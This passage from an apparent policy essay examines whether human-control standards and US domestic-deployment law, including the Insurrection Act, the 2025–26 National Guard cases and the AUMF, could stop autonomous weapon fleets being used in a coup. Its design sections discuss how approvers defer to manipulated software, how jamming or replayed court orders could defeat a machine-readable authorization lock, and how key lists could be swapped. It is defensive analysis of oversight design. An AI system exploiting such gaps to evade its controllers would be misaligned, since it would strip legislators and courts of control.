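Turkey told the same UN session that the text does not require constant direct human control and does not rule out autonomous functions within limits a person has already authorized. American practitioners read their own standard similarly. An essay in War on the Rocks argues that human judgment means authorizing force before the weapon is deployed. It adds that many conventional weapons also lack continuous human oversight, and that the directive does not prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

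| Standard | What a person has to judge | What the border fleet would need |
|---|---|---|
| Article 36's meaningful human control | Each attack | An informed operator who starts every attack |
| Tracking and tracing | No particular act | A design that responds to relevant moral reasons, and someone who understands it and can answer for it |
| Directive 3000.09 | The type of weapon, then its use | Two senior reviews, then a commander's standing order |
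| The Senate committee's draft | The same, with supervision | Also operators who can watch and stop the fleet, and records of how it chose targets |
| The UN text as Turkey reads it | The limits of the mission | One order that sets those limits |

Article 36 campaigners and American practitioners writing in War on the Rocks disagree about whether it is useful to require a human to set a mission's limits. The campaigners think the requirement adds nothing, because humans always set those limits. The practitioners think this is when human judgment matters, because a person can still weigh the whole operation.

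Article 36's version is also more workable than it looks. Approving all 10,000 of the fleet's daily decisions would occupy 42 people full time, but the law of war defines an attack as an act of violence against an adversary, which excludes following a van or blocking a road. On an ordinary day the fleet might carry out no attacks, and a few operators could properly judge the rare exception. A lock on the gun is feasible for the same reason and leaves the same gap. The machines could take up positions around a parliament without carrying out an attack, so the operators would have nothing to judge.

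In August 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed a blunter rule. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, and to limit the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. The draft the experts were considering had no such ban. The paper also warned that weapons built to attack people might end up being used in law enforcement. Legislators would fear a fleet much less if it could shoot at a tank but not at a person, and the rule would apply no matter how carefully a commander had used his judgment.

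### When approval becomes a formality

All of these standards assume that the person who approves is thinking. Psychologists have studied how often people stop thinking when a machine advises them, a tendency called automation bias. In an early experiment, reported in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention. The instruments were always right, and the students knew it. When the aid missed a problem, only 59% of the students who had it responded correctly, compared with 97% of those who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the instruments contradicted it.

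Results from students in a simulator may not hold for officers, and automation bias varies with experience. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, and some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it, those who knew a little relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Training might therefore help, but an afternoon's introduction to the software could leave approvers at the level of knowledge where the bias is strongest.

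The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 involved trained crews with lives at stake. One American general later described the crews' work as almost a full day of boredom followed by a minute of panic. The British inquiry into the Tornado found that the crew had about a minute to decide. The aircraft had not answered the signal that identifies friends, and the battery's own communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the sky. The computer's criteria for a radar-seeking missile were too broad, and training had focused much more on recognizing threats than on spotting false alarms. A person decided to fire, but almost everything that person knew came from the system that had made the mistake.

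Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) recounts that in the F/A-18 case, a battery received an order to bring its launchers to "ready" when a missile appeared to be approaching. The system was in an automatic mode, so the approval to ready the launchers resulted in a launch that nobody had decided on.

The most disputed evidence comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system which the officers said had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a strike, mostly to check that the person was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval.

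The Israeli military rejected this description. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said its information systems are only tools for analysts, who must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and in its own orders. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. Outsiders cannot check either account against the records. The two accounts do not conflict on every point, though, because an army can require an independent examination and still have officers who finish it in 20 seconds.

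If the officers' figures were right, one person working at that speed could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. No arrangement of signatures would make such a review informed. The Australian Army Research Centre cites Horowitz and Scharre's conclusion that informed action is central to meaningful human control. The information needed depends on the case, but it must be enough to judge whether the attack is lawful, and checking someone's sex is far from enough.

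If software classifies aircraft correctly 99% of the time and a tired officer manages 90%, an officer who keeps overruling the software will cause more deaths. This is a fair argument for deferring to the software's classifications. But an officer who defers is no longer an independent check, so a plotter who controlled the software would get the officer's approval too. He could have the screen label the crowd at the legislature's door as armed, and the people who were supposed to stop him would see a false threat, as the Patriot crew did.

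### Good judgment by the wrong person

Careful approvers would not remove the larger problem, which is that a commander can meet these standards while staging a coup. Imagine that a general sends sixty armed border drones to the legislature and spends the night at a console with live video of every gate. He knows exactly what each weapon would do, no drone may fire until he presses a button, and in the morning he takes full responsibility on television. He has met Article 36's three requirements, probably better than most honest commanders would. The terminate-or-ask rule also helps him, because a drone that began to stray from its commander's intentions, in this case the plan for the coup, would have to stop or ask him what to do.

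Human control standards grew out of the law of war, which binds both sides equally, whoever is in the right. A soldier in an invading army who attacks only military targets and spares civilians has obeyed it. This equal treatment is deliberate and useful, because otherwise each army would claim that its just cause excused its crimes. Standards based on that law therefore require a person to make an informed and careful decision to use force, but they don't require that person to have any right to give the order, which is what matters in a coup.

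Defenders of the standards could point out that the standards also require obedience to the law. Under the directive, people who use these weapons must follow the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and rules of engagement. None of these rules determines who may govern. Lawyers must also review each weapon against domestic law, but they do so before the military buys or modifies it, so the review cannot catch an illegal order given later.

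The tracking condition offers a better defence. If a system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons, these surely include the public's reasons for not wanting a coup, and a fleet that helped the general would fail the test. But somebody has to decide whose reasons count. If the general's staff configured the fleet, it will track the general's reasons. If it is supposed to track the public's, the machines must recognize a coup for themselves, and preventing one then depends on their design instead of on the human in control.

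Greece came closest to addressing authority when it told the UN group that control should run through an appropriate human chain of command. A colonel who used the fleet without orders would break that chain, so such a rule has some value against a mutiny. A self-coup need not break the chain, because the plotter is at the top of it.

Human control can also obstruct a coup by keeping people in the force who might refuse orders. Article 36 argued that the law gets its strength from people who are free to break it and choose not to. If each operator could handle attacks for only ten drones, the general's sixty drones would need six operators on every shift, and any of them could walk out, as his soldiers once could have. The campaigners' strict standard therefore helps much more here than the American one, which one commander can satisfy before launch. But even if all six operators refused,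 they could only withhold fire, and the drones would go on blocking the doors.

### Would a name on the record deter?

Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), delivered at the Geneva talks in March, argues that responsibility and control depend on each other, and that there can be no meaningful accountability without meaningful human control. A supporter of the standards could apply this argument to coups. Even if a plotter can meet the standard, doing so leaves a record of who ordered what, and people who expect to stand trial behave more cautiously.

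The record adds very little in the leader's case, because coup leaders are rarely hard to identify. They go on television to announce that they are in charge. Yoon Suk Yeol did so within minutes of his cabinet meeting, and the courts convicted him even though he had destroyed a document that would have helped show what happened. A leader who succeeds may control the prosecutors, and a president may be able to promise pardons in advance.

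Courts often cannot establish what subordinates knew, however, as the acquittal of the helicopter commander in Seoul showed. A log of what each approver saw on the screen might have settled the question, for or against the commander.

The effect on an officer's choice is easy to work out with invented payoffs. Suppose he is asked to sign for the drones at the legislature. If the coup succeeds, signing earns him a promotion worth 1, and refusing costs him his career, worth −2. If it fails, refusing costs nothing. Signing then costs 5, but only if prosecutors can prove that he knew what he was signing, which has a probability of d. Let p be his estimate of the chance that the coup succeeds. He does better by signing when

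p − 5d(1 − p) > −2p, that is, when p > 5d / (3 + 5d).

If prosecutors could prove their case 30% of the time, he would sign once he thought the coup had more than a 33% chance of succeeding. If good records raised that rate to 90%, he would hold out until he thought the chance was above 60%. That is a real gain, and it affects the people whose hesitation mattered in Seoul. But it disappears once the plotters convince him that they have, say, a 70% chance, and their first broadcast is meant to do that.

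The gain also depends on the records surviving a coup attempt. The Senate committee's draft would have systems record how they chose their targets, but a plotter in command of the department that held those records could delete them, or announce that he would. A copy sent directly to a court or to the opposition in the legislature would be harder to reach. If officers knew about that copy, it might do more to keep them honest than the control standard that produced it.

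## Legal triggers for domestic deployment as the checkpoint

A general can meet human control standards by supervising every weapon outside the legislature and still have no right to be there. That right depends on domestic deployment laws, which set the conditions under which a government may use soldiers on its own territory and determine who decides whether those conditions exist. An autonomous force could treat that decision as a key and stay out of the country's interior until it received a valid legal finding.

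American law is a good test of this idea. Donald Trump has repeatedly relied on one of its lesser-known provisions since June 2025, and judges have had to decide how closely to examine his reasons for using it.

### The general bar and its exceptions

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to execute the laws unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly authorizes it. Offenders face a fine or up to two years in prison, according to the text in Zdatny's *Notes on the Posse Comitatus Act* (2026). Unlike a PAL, the Act does not physically block anything, and it has an effect only when a prosecutor or judge applies it.

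The Posse Comitatus Act's ban on using troops to execute the laws has gaps. It does not apply to the National Guard's part-time state troops while they answer to their governors, as they normally do. According to the Oregon Legislature's *The Posse Comitatus Act* (2019), it does not apply to the Coast Guard either. The executive branch has also long maintained that soldiers who protect federal staff and buildings are not executing the laws.

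The main exception is the Insurrection Act, a group of statutes whose earliest version dates from 1792. Section 12406, a separate law also in Title 10 of the US Code, lets the president call state National Guard members into federal service. The table summarizes the conditions.

| Provision | Condition | The state's part |
|---|---|---|
| Insurrection Act, section 251 | An insurrection against a state's government | The legislature must ask for help, or the governor if it cannot meet |
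| Insurrection Act, section 252 | The president considers that obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts | None |
| Insurrection Act, section 253 | Violence or conspiracy that deprives people of constitutional rights the state fails to protect, or that obstructs federal law | None |
| Section 12406 | Invasion or rebellion, or the danger of either, or the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law | Orders go "through the governors" |

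Before using troops under the Insurrection Act, the president must issue a proclamation ordering the insurgents to disperse within a limited time. He does not have to set out his evidence, list the troops' tasks or give an end date. Section 12406 requires no more detail. Trump's memorandum of 7 June 2025, which relied on it, named no city and covered any place where protests against immigration enforcement were happening or likely.

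Small differences in the Insurrection Act's wording can affect who decides whether its conditions are met. Section 252, as reproduced in Brookings' *Insurrection Act and Related Authorities* (2020), applies whenever the president "considers" that enforcement has become impracticable, whereas section 251 applies whenever "there is" an insurrection. Joshua Braver, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, argues that only section 252 entitles the president to deference on whether the condition exists, according to Reason's *The Case Against Deferring to Presidential Invocations of the Insurrection Act* (2026). The conventional view is that judges would defer broadly under the whole Act.

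### How closely judges look

The dispute goes back to two Supreme Court cases. In *Martin v. Mott* (1827), a New York militiaman had refused to report for duty in the War of 1812, and the Court ruled that the president alone decided whether the danger justified calling up the militia. In *Sterling v. Constantin* (1932), the governor of Texas had declared martial law to limit oil production. The Court accepted that an official who faces disorder has a "permitted range of honest judgment", but it examined the facts and found that the governor had exceeded it.

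In June 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, combined the two cases into one test, which its *State of Oregon v. Trump* (2025) restates. The president's decision must reflect a "colorable", or at least plausible, assessment of the facts and law within a range of honest judgment. Judges therefore review the decision, but only to decide whether an honest president could have reached it, so a mistaken decision can still pass.

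### Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago

The Los Angeles case began with protests against immigration raids. Trump ordered 4,000 members of the California National Guard into federal service for 60 days. The only statute he cited was section 12406, according to the Ninth Circuit in *Newsom v. Trump* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that no president had deployed a state's Guard without its governor's permission since 1965. California sued on 9 June. Three days later Judge Charles Breyer of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) ruled that the call-up did not meet the statute's conditions, and the Ninth Circuit suspended his order the same day.

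On 19 June three appeals judges unanimously let the president keep control of the California Guard while the case continued. They thought he had probably been "unable" to enforce the law with the regular forces. They also rejected California's argument that he had bypassed the governor. The Pentagon had sent its orders to the head of the state's Guard, who may issue orders in the governor's name, and Democracy Docket's *Appeals Court Upholds Trump’s Control of California National Guard* reports that the judges counted this as going through the governor. In a passage quoted by Missoula Current, the judges added that even a real failure to do so would not have stopped the call-up, because the remedy would be to send the order properly. In effect, the governor could not refuse the order even though it had to go through him.

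In September 2025 Breyer ruled after a trial that the troops had violated the Posse Comitatus Act by setting up perimeters, blocking traffic and controlling crowds. These actions are close to what soldiers do when they surround a parliament, and none of them involves firing a weapon. The appeals court put that ruling on hold too.

In Portland, Trump called up 200 members of the Oregon Guard to protect an immigration office. A Ninth Circuit panel found this probably lawful on 20 October 2025. Two days later the court declined to rehear the Los Angeles case, and Judge Marsha Berzon, in a statement joined by ten colleagues, criticized the deference that the decision in that case had shown the president (*Newsom v. Trump*, 2025). The court did agree to rehear the Portland case before a larger panel. That December one of the court's judges urged the panel to abandon the "honest judgment" test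 when a state objects, citing the history of the constitutional clause under which states may ask for federal protection against domestic violence (Ninth Circuit, 2025).

The Chicago case reached the Supreme Court. Trump had called up 300 members of the Illinois Guard on 4 October 2025 and added troops from Texas, and a trial judge had blocked the deployment five days later. The Supreme Court's *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), decided by six votes to three on 23 December, left the block in place. The majority reasoned as follows:

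1. "Regular forces" in section 12406 probably means the regular military, so the president must be unable to execute the laws with the army before he may call up the Guard on this ground.
2. The Posse Comitatus Act forbids the army to execute the laws unless another legal provision allows it. The president therefore needs such a provision first.
3. The government cited only the president's inherent power to protect federal staff and property. It also maintained that protecting them does not count as executing the laws, so it could not use that power to meet a condition about executing the laws.

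The third ground of section 12406 now applies only when some other legal authority provides an exception to the Posse Comitatus Act, which links the two checkpoints. The Court did not decide how far judges may review the president's findings. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with the result on narrower grounds, noted that the decision did not affect the Insurrection Act and might lead presidents to use the regular army more.

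Eight days later the Ninth Circuit ordered the last 300 troops in Los Angeles returned to the governor's control. SFist's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Trump Must Return Control of National Guard* (2025) reports that Trump gave up the three deployments for the time being but promised to "come back, perhaps in a much different and stronger form".

In the latest ruling, on 23 October 2026, a split Ninth Circuit panel upheld Breyer's injunction, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Blocks Trump's Calif. National Guard Deployment*. The panel also rejected the claim that Los Angeles had faced a rebellion, holding that it fell outside the range of honest judgment. Somin's *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (2026) welcomes this as limited deference. Braver's *Deference, the Insurrection Act, and Statutory History* (2026) agrees with the result but objects to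 the court calling its standard "highly deferential", and argues that the history of these statutes weighs against such deference. Both descriptions are fair, since the test was lenient but still caught an implausible claim. However, the final answer on the original order came more than sixteen months after the president gave it, long after the troops had gone home.

No court in these cases ruled on the Insurrection Act. If Trump invoked it, lower courts would have little recent guidance on how far to defer to him.

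### A parliament that can call the soldiers back

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, gives legislators a role that American law does not. Since 1968 it has let the federal government use soldiers against organized, armed insurgents if a danger threatens the existence or the free democratic order of the country or one of its states, the state concerned cannot or will not deal with it, and the police are not enough. The government must then stop if either chamber of parliament, the elected Bundestag or the Bundesrat, demands it. A chancellor cannot dismiss the Bundesrat's members because they represent the state governments.

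The German rule lets either chamber halt a deployment, but soldiers may already be in the streets when the chambers vote. South Korea's rule is similar, and it worked in 2024 because enough legislators got past the cordon. Germany's two chambers help a little, because a plotter would have to keep both from meeting. No German government has used this power to deploy soldiers, so nobody knows how quickly either chamber would act or whether the soldiers would obey it.

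### A finding that machines can check

Suppose the border fleet's software lets it work only on its strip within the country. To leave, it needs a digital finding that gives the legal provision, the place, the permitted tasks, the number of machines and the start and end times, and carries the signatures the law requires. Each machine checks the signatures as it would for new rules of engagement, and rejects a finding with a blank field. The machines would have rejected Trump's memorandum of June 2025 because it named no place. This would improve on a paper finding, because the president would have to name a place and list the tasks before any machine left the strip.

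The machines could not check whether the finding was true, because neither a sensor nor a field in a form can settle what "unable" means. In the Chicago case, the trial judge took the word to mean literally incapable of executing the law, which would require the president to show that enforcement is impossible. Justice Samuel Alito replied in dissent that a lawyer may tell a judge he is "unable" to start a trial because he has to argue another case that day. On that reading, the president need only show that enforcement would require an unacceptable sacrifice.

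The value of the finding depends on who signs it. Under most current provisions the president signs alone, which protects the country against a rogue general but not against a self-coup. Requiring the governor's signature as well would protect a state against the president. But that requirement would also have let Alabama's governor, George Wallace, block Lyndon Johnson's 1965 call-up of the Alabama Guard to protect civil rights marchers whom Wallace would not protect.

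A judge could sign the finding in advance, as judges do with search warrants, but would hear only the government's side and have to decide within hours. If the finding later came before a court, judges would also be reviewing a colleague's decision. Legislators have the best claim to speak for the public, but they may be the least able to act in a coup because the machines could be surrounding them.

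It seems best to let the president open the lock for a short time and require the legislature's approval to keep it open. Elizabeth Goitein and Joseph Nunn propose a similar rule for human troops in their plan to reform the Insurrection Act. According to the Brennan Center for Justice's summary, Congress would have to approve any deployment longer than seven days, and courts could review the decision. Seven days is reasonable for a riot, but it is more than fifty times as long as the South Korean Assembly needed to vote down martial law, so the legislature would have to approve any deployment of autonomous forces in the capital beforehand.

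### When a court suspends the finding

At present, a court that stops a deployment sends its order to officials, who must then tell the troops. If the machines checked the court's signature themselves, the order would reach them directly, and the official who deployed the force could not ignore or delay it. This may be the strongest argument for machine-readable findings.

The software would have to handle conflicting orders like those of June 2025. The president had already put the force under federal control when, on 12 June, Breyer ordered it returned to the governor. An appeals court suspended Breyer's order within hours. JURIST's *US Ninth Circuit blocks removal of California National Guard from federal control* reports that both rulings came that Thursday. The table applies three possible rules to a simplified version of the Los Angeles sequence, with an invented fifth message.

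| Message received | Rule: obey the latest | Rule: obey the narrowest | Rule: match each cancellation to its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The president's finding | Deploy | Deploy | Deploy |
| 2. The trial court suspends message 1 | Withdraw | Withdraw | Withdraw |
| 3. The appeals court cancels message 2 | Deploy | Stay out | Deploy |
| 4. The trial court suspends message 1 again on new grounds | Withdraw | Stay out | Withdraw |
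| 5. Someone resends a genuine old copy of message 3 | Deploy | Stay out | Stay out |

If the machines obeyed the latest message they received, anyone with a copy of an old court order could send them back into the city. If they obeyed the narrowest, one mistaken ruling would keep them out even after a higher court had overturned it. The remaining rule avoids both problems by numbering every message and requiring each cancellation to name the message it cancels. A copy of message 3 can cancel only message 2, so message 4 still applies.

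This rule fails if a message never arrives. If a plotter jams the radio link after message 1, the machines will have received only the president's finding. To prevent this, a court office could broadcast a signed list of valid findings at regular intervals, and the machines would withdraw if they had no recent list. If the list came every six hours, a suspended force could keep operating for up to six hours, about as long as martial law lasted in South Korea. If it came every ten minutes, a short radio failure would pull the machines away from people they were lawfully protecting. The short interval is better for machines in the capital, except for the legislature's own guard, because a plotter could jam the broadcast to make that guard withdraw.

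The force also needs a procedure for stopping. Breyer gave the government until noon the next day to comply with his June order, and machines would need such a deadline too. A robot holding a crowd away from a burning building should not switch off as soon as it receives an order to withdraw. It might stop detaining people at once, hand its post to the police and leave by a set route within an hour.

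The designers would also have to choose which judges hold keys. If any of the more than 600 federal trial judges could halt any force, a plotter could block a lawful deployment with the help of one friendly or frightened judge. If only the Supreme Court could, the wait might be long. In Chicago, the trial judge acted five days after the call-up, and the Supreme Court acted eighty days after it. A randomly chosen panel of three trial judges, with a quick appeal, would be harder to capture than one judge and much faster than the Supreme Court.

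None of this protects the list of valid keys. If the defence ministry can replace the list in a software update, a president can remove the courts' keys and then issue the finding. Changes to the list would therefore need signatures from the courts.

### How well the trigger suits a lock

This trigger meets the five conditions for a workable lock much better than a patrol does. A finding is a discrete authorization that everyone can recognize. The law forbids domestic use by default, and the army can do almost all its other work while it waits for a finding, so refusing one does little harm on an ordinary day.

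Domestic deployment has also been rare, though that depends on the president. Goitein told PBS NewsHour's *What is the Insurrection Act* in January 2026 that the nine presidencies before Trump's second term, excluding his first, had produced only two deployments to quell unrest or enforce the law. She counted seven deployments, requests or attempts in the first year of his second term. Approvers could easily handle seven requests a year. But an army that receives seven such orders a year may stop treating them as extraordinary, and its officers would then be less alarmed and less likely to question them.

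A single finding can cover a very large amount of activity. The finding of June 2025 supported a call-up of 4,000 people for 60 days, or up to 240,000 person-days of duty. At the border fleet's 10,000 consequential decisions a day, a 60-day finding would cover 600,000 decisions. The decision to send troops into Los Angeles was easy to identify, but it took a trial to establish whether they were executing the laws once there. The limits on place, tasks and force would still have to come from mission orders and rules of engagement.

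The larger problem is that the person who can authorize deployment may be the one planning the coup. A 2022 statement by the Brennan Center for Justice to the House committee on the Capitol attack argued that the attack would have given Trump an excuse to invoke the Insurrection Act and shut down Congress. The Act would have given him no right to block the transfer of power, but invoking it would have put troops in the Capitol while courts considered the matter. On the day of the attack, the need for Pentagon officials' approval held back troops who could have helped Congress.

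A president may not need a statute to deploy the military domestically. Mirasola (2023) traces two theories of inherent presidential power to use the military in domestic unrest and disputes both. On the available evidence, Trump relied on one of them in June 2020 to send thousands of Guard members into Washington during the Black Lives Matter protests. A legal trigger matters most in the capital, but it is also weakest there because Washington's Guard has no governor to bypass. If protecting federal property requires no finding, an order to secure the legislature requires none either, and a lock that followed current law would allow that order.

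The trigger does not apply to police forces, because the Posse Comitatus Act restricts soldiers, not police officers. Chula Vista's police drones fly over the city every day as part of their normal work. The border fleet needs a finding to enter the capital if the army owns it, but not if the government transfers the same machines to a border police agency.

A law for autonomous forces could therefore base the trigger on the machines rather than on their owner. It might require a finding whenever more than, say, twenty armed machines operate together outside their assigned area, whichever agency runs them. Chula Vista's seven unarmed drones would be unaffected. A large police department that wanted thirty armed robots for a hostage rescue might need a finding first, and it would object that twenty is arbitrary. But machines can apply a numerical limit, unlike a term such as "rebellion".

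### Would narrower triggers help?

Reformers think the Insurrection Act's wording is far too broad. Bob Bauer, a former White House counsel, said on a Lawfare podcast (2024) that a protest out of control for three hours could arguably satisfy the text, because the Act doesn't define "domestic violence". Just Security's *Good Governance Paper No. 6* asks whether a handful of people who conspire to break a federal law could justify sending in the Marines. One proposal in Executive Functions' *Trump Threatens to Invoke the Insurrection Act* would require violence that overwhelms federal, state and local authorities together. McCord (2026), in *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work*, would replace the scattered provisions with a single modern statute that courts can enforce.

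Precise triggers matter even more for an autonomous fleet, because it would carry out a vague order immediately and in full, without the questions and delays of the soldiers in Seoul. Any vagueness in the trigger therefore benefits whoever controls the fleet.

One argument against narrowing the legal triggers is that they might then exclude emergencies legislators did not foresee. Kavanaugh imagined a mob threatening judges inside a federal courthouse in Philadelphia, with the police outnumbered and the army unable to get there in time. Under the Chicago ruling, he wrote, the president presumably could not call up the Guard on the ground that he was unable to enforce the law. Broad wording has also let presidents protect people whom their states had abandoned. Goitein and Nunn (2023), who want to reform the Insurrection Act, acknowledge in *An Army Turned Inward* that earlier presidents used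 it on behalf of marginalized communities.

Some opponents doubt that Congress has the power to narrow the triggers. *Don’t Fear the Insurrection Act*, from the Center for Immigration Studies, a group that favours stricter immigration control, cites Dwight Eisenhower's attorney general, who had "grave doubts" that Congress could limit the president's constitutional power to enforce the laws and keep the peace. The Chicago ruling gives this view little support because the majority applied a limit that Congress had written, but the majority avoided deciding how far the president's inherent power extends.

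Congress may not have to act to narrow the triggers. Braver and Desai (2026) argue in *Why the Insurrection Act's Broadest Trigger Should Be Read Narrowly* that the Act's drafting history already places substantial limits on the president. Judges could adopt that reading now, but a later court could abandon it just as easily.

How well the law restrains a president depends mostly on who judges the facts. If the president decides whether violence has overwhelmed the police, one willing to lie can meet the stricter test too, by telling a bigger lie. The narrower wording would still help when the lie is easy to see, as it was for the judges who considered the supposed rebellion in Los Angeles. But if a court can suspend a finding within hours and the machines obey the court directly, even the present wording would restrain a president considerably, and Kavanaugh's courthouse could still be protected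 in the meantime.

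## Standing authorizations that outlast their reasons

A court can suspend a deployment finding within hours, but only if someone sues. Most standing authorizations never come before a judge, so they stay valid until they expire or someone withdraws them. Suppose the approvers let 100 of the border drones patrol the roads around the capital for an international summit, under an order with no end date. After the summit, the drones go back to the border. Two years later, a commander who wants them outside the legislature needs no new signatures, because the summit order still covers those roads.

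The order survived because nobody had a reason to end it. The commander lost nothing by keeping it, and whoever decided to end it would have had to answer for any attack that followed. It was also nobody's job to check whether old orders still made sense. American law on war and emergencies has left permissions in force for decades in the same way.

### The authorization of 2001

Congress passed its *Authorization for Use of Military Force* (2001) three days after the attacks of 11 September. It lets the president use "all necessary and appropriate force" against those who "he determines" planned, authorized, committed or aided the attacks, or harbored the attackers. It names no enemy or place and has no end date. According to testimony to the US House of Representatives (2021), Congress clearly had al-Qaeda and Afghanistan in mind but wrote in general terms because it did not yet know for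 certain who was responsible. The authorization's stated purpose is to prevent future terrorism by the same people, and nobody can certify that no future attack will come.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires a president to stop using forces in hostilities after 60 days unless Congress permits more time (Bomboy, 2026, *Looking Back*). Congress specified in the 2001 authorization that it counts as that permission, so the 60-day limit does not apply to operations against any group it covers.

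Presidents then applied the 2001 authorization to groups formed years later. Al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula dates from 2009 and the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria (ISIS) from 2013, according to Foresight by Meridian's *Authority Will Not Sleep*. Government lawyers treated the Arabian group as an "associated force" of al-Qaeda. They also placed ISIS under the authorization, which was harder to justify because ISIS was known to have split with al-Qaeda, as the conflict research organization Crisis Group points out.

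The officials who used the permission also decided whom it covered. The government's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* for 2019 defends this practice. It says that a terrorist label alone is not enough and that senior officials add a group only after studying its links with al-Qaeda or the Taliban and its part in the fighting. But Crisis Group describes two uses of force against Islamic State affiliates that the first Trump administration declared covered only afterwards. Congress responded by asking for a report every six months that lists each group and the legal basis for attacking it.

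Reports on the 2001 authorization have not led to a fresh decision about it. The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026), a separate annual update covering 2025, lists "No change" for the authorization's scope, the groups it covers and the criteria for adding more. This is a proper answer because the update is supposed to describe changes, but officials can give it every year without reconsidering anything. The update cites the 2001 authorization for strikes on ISIS in Nigeria on 25 December 2025, while its introduction cites the president's constitutional powers for the use of force in Nigeria.

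Critics such as Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, think successive administrations stretched the authorization beyond any reasonable reading. Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, agrees that many members of Congress thought they were authorizing force only against groups with a real connection to the September 11 attacks. But Goldsmith adds that Congress has since quietly approved and managed the wider war by other means, which makes the extension look less like a deception of Congress. Goldsmith also considers the authorization much less important now, partly because presidents rely on their own constitutional powers instead.

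The authorization was still in force in September 2026, and a bill to repeal it had not moved through the House. Bomboy cites a 2021 count that found presidents had acted under it in at least 22 countries. An earlier bill would have replaced it with narrower powers in approved "terrorist hot spots", but it failed (Washington Times, 2025). The law professor Carlissa Carson told the newspaper that the authorization had lasted partly because it was so broad. That seems right, since a broad permission is likely to have more users who would lose something if it ended.

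### Repealing two finished wars

The 1991 and 2002 authorizations against Iraq clearly outlasted their purposes. Congress passed the later one against the "continuing threat posed by Iraq", which then meant Saddam Hussein's government, and that government fell in 2003. Yet in 2020 Donald Trump cited the 2002 text, along with his constitutional powers, as authority for killing the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani (Roll Call, *Congress inches toward reclaiming war powers with AUMF repeals*, 2025). A permission written for one enemy had become useful against another, as the summit order did for the commander.

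The House first voted to repeal the 2002 text in 2019, as part of the annual defence bill, but the final version left the repeal out. The House voted for repeal again in 2020, 2021 and 2022. The Senate agreed in 2023, but the repeal did not become law because the House's 2021 vote had come in an earlier Congress (JURIST, *US Senate votes to repeal Iraq military authorizations*, 2025). Both Iraq authorizations remained in force until 18 December 2025, when Trump signed a defence law that repealed them. Congress had last repealed a war authorization in 1971, when it withdrew the one for Vietnam. Young and Kaine, who sponsored the Iraq repeal, call the old texts "zombie war declarations" in *Formally ending Iraq wars is a victory for the American people* (2026).

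Task & Purpose, a military news site, predicted that the repeal would not change a president's ability to send troops into combat. The evidence so far supports this, since American forces went on fighting ISIS and al-Qaeda in Iraq and Syria under the 2001 text, according to the White House. Withdrawing a permission does little if its holder has another that covers the same act. In 2026 Senator Mike Lee was leading an effort to repeal another authorization for the Middle East, left over from the Cold War, as KSL reported in *Sen. Mike Lee spearheads effort to repeal the country's oldest military authorization*.

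### Emergencies renewed every year

*The Problems with the 2001 AUMF and How to Fix Them*, by the advocacy group Human Rights First, lists the lack of an end date among the authorization's main faults. But national emergencies show that an end date alone may not be enough. Declaring one gives a president special powers, such as the power to block foreign property. Under the National Emergencies Act, the emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains that the act's drafters did not foresee that each president would simply renew the existing emergencies.

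Jimmy Carter declared the oldest surviving national emergency in November 1979, after Iranians took American hostages. Iran freed them in January 1981, but Ronald Reagan and every president since have renewed the emergency each year, according to Little (2025). Joe Biden began his reasons for renewing it in 2024 with "Our relations with Iran have not yet normalized" (Federal Register, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2024). Donald Trump began his with the same words in the notice he issued on 3 November (White House, *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran*, 2026).

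The renewals may be justified. Both notices explain that the United States is still carrying out its 1981 agreements with Iran, and ending the emergency could disturb legal arrangements that depend on it. But because this reason applies equally well every year, officials can repeat it without examining current conditions.

Other entries in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) are harder to defend. In 2014, Barack Obama ended the substantive provisions of a 2003 emergency about Iraqi property but left the emergency itself in place, and Trump renewed it in May 2026. An emergency about Russian uranium expired in June 2013, but a year earlier Obama had declared a new one that protected the same property. The 2009 swine flu emergency seems never to have been ended or renewed.

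The rule also makes it very hard to end an emergency against the president's wishes. In 2019 majorities in both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency on the southern border. He vetoed the resolution, and they lacked the two-thirds needed to override him. If the law had required Congress to approve a continuation, those same votes would have ended the emergency. Joe Biden ended it in 2021, and Trump reinstated it on the first day of his second term. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) quotes Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

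### How long a stale permission lasts

A permission is stale if it is still valid after the reason for it has gone. How long it stays stale depends on how often people review it and how often they renew it without checking the reason. Suppose reviews come every T days and the reason disappears at a random moment. If reviewers always notice, the permission stays stale for T/2 days on average.

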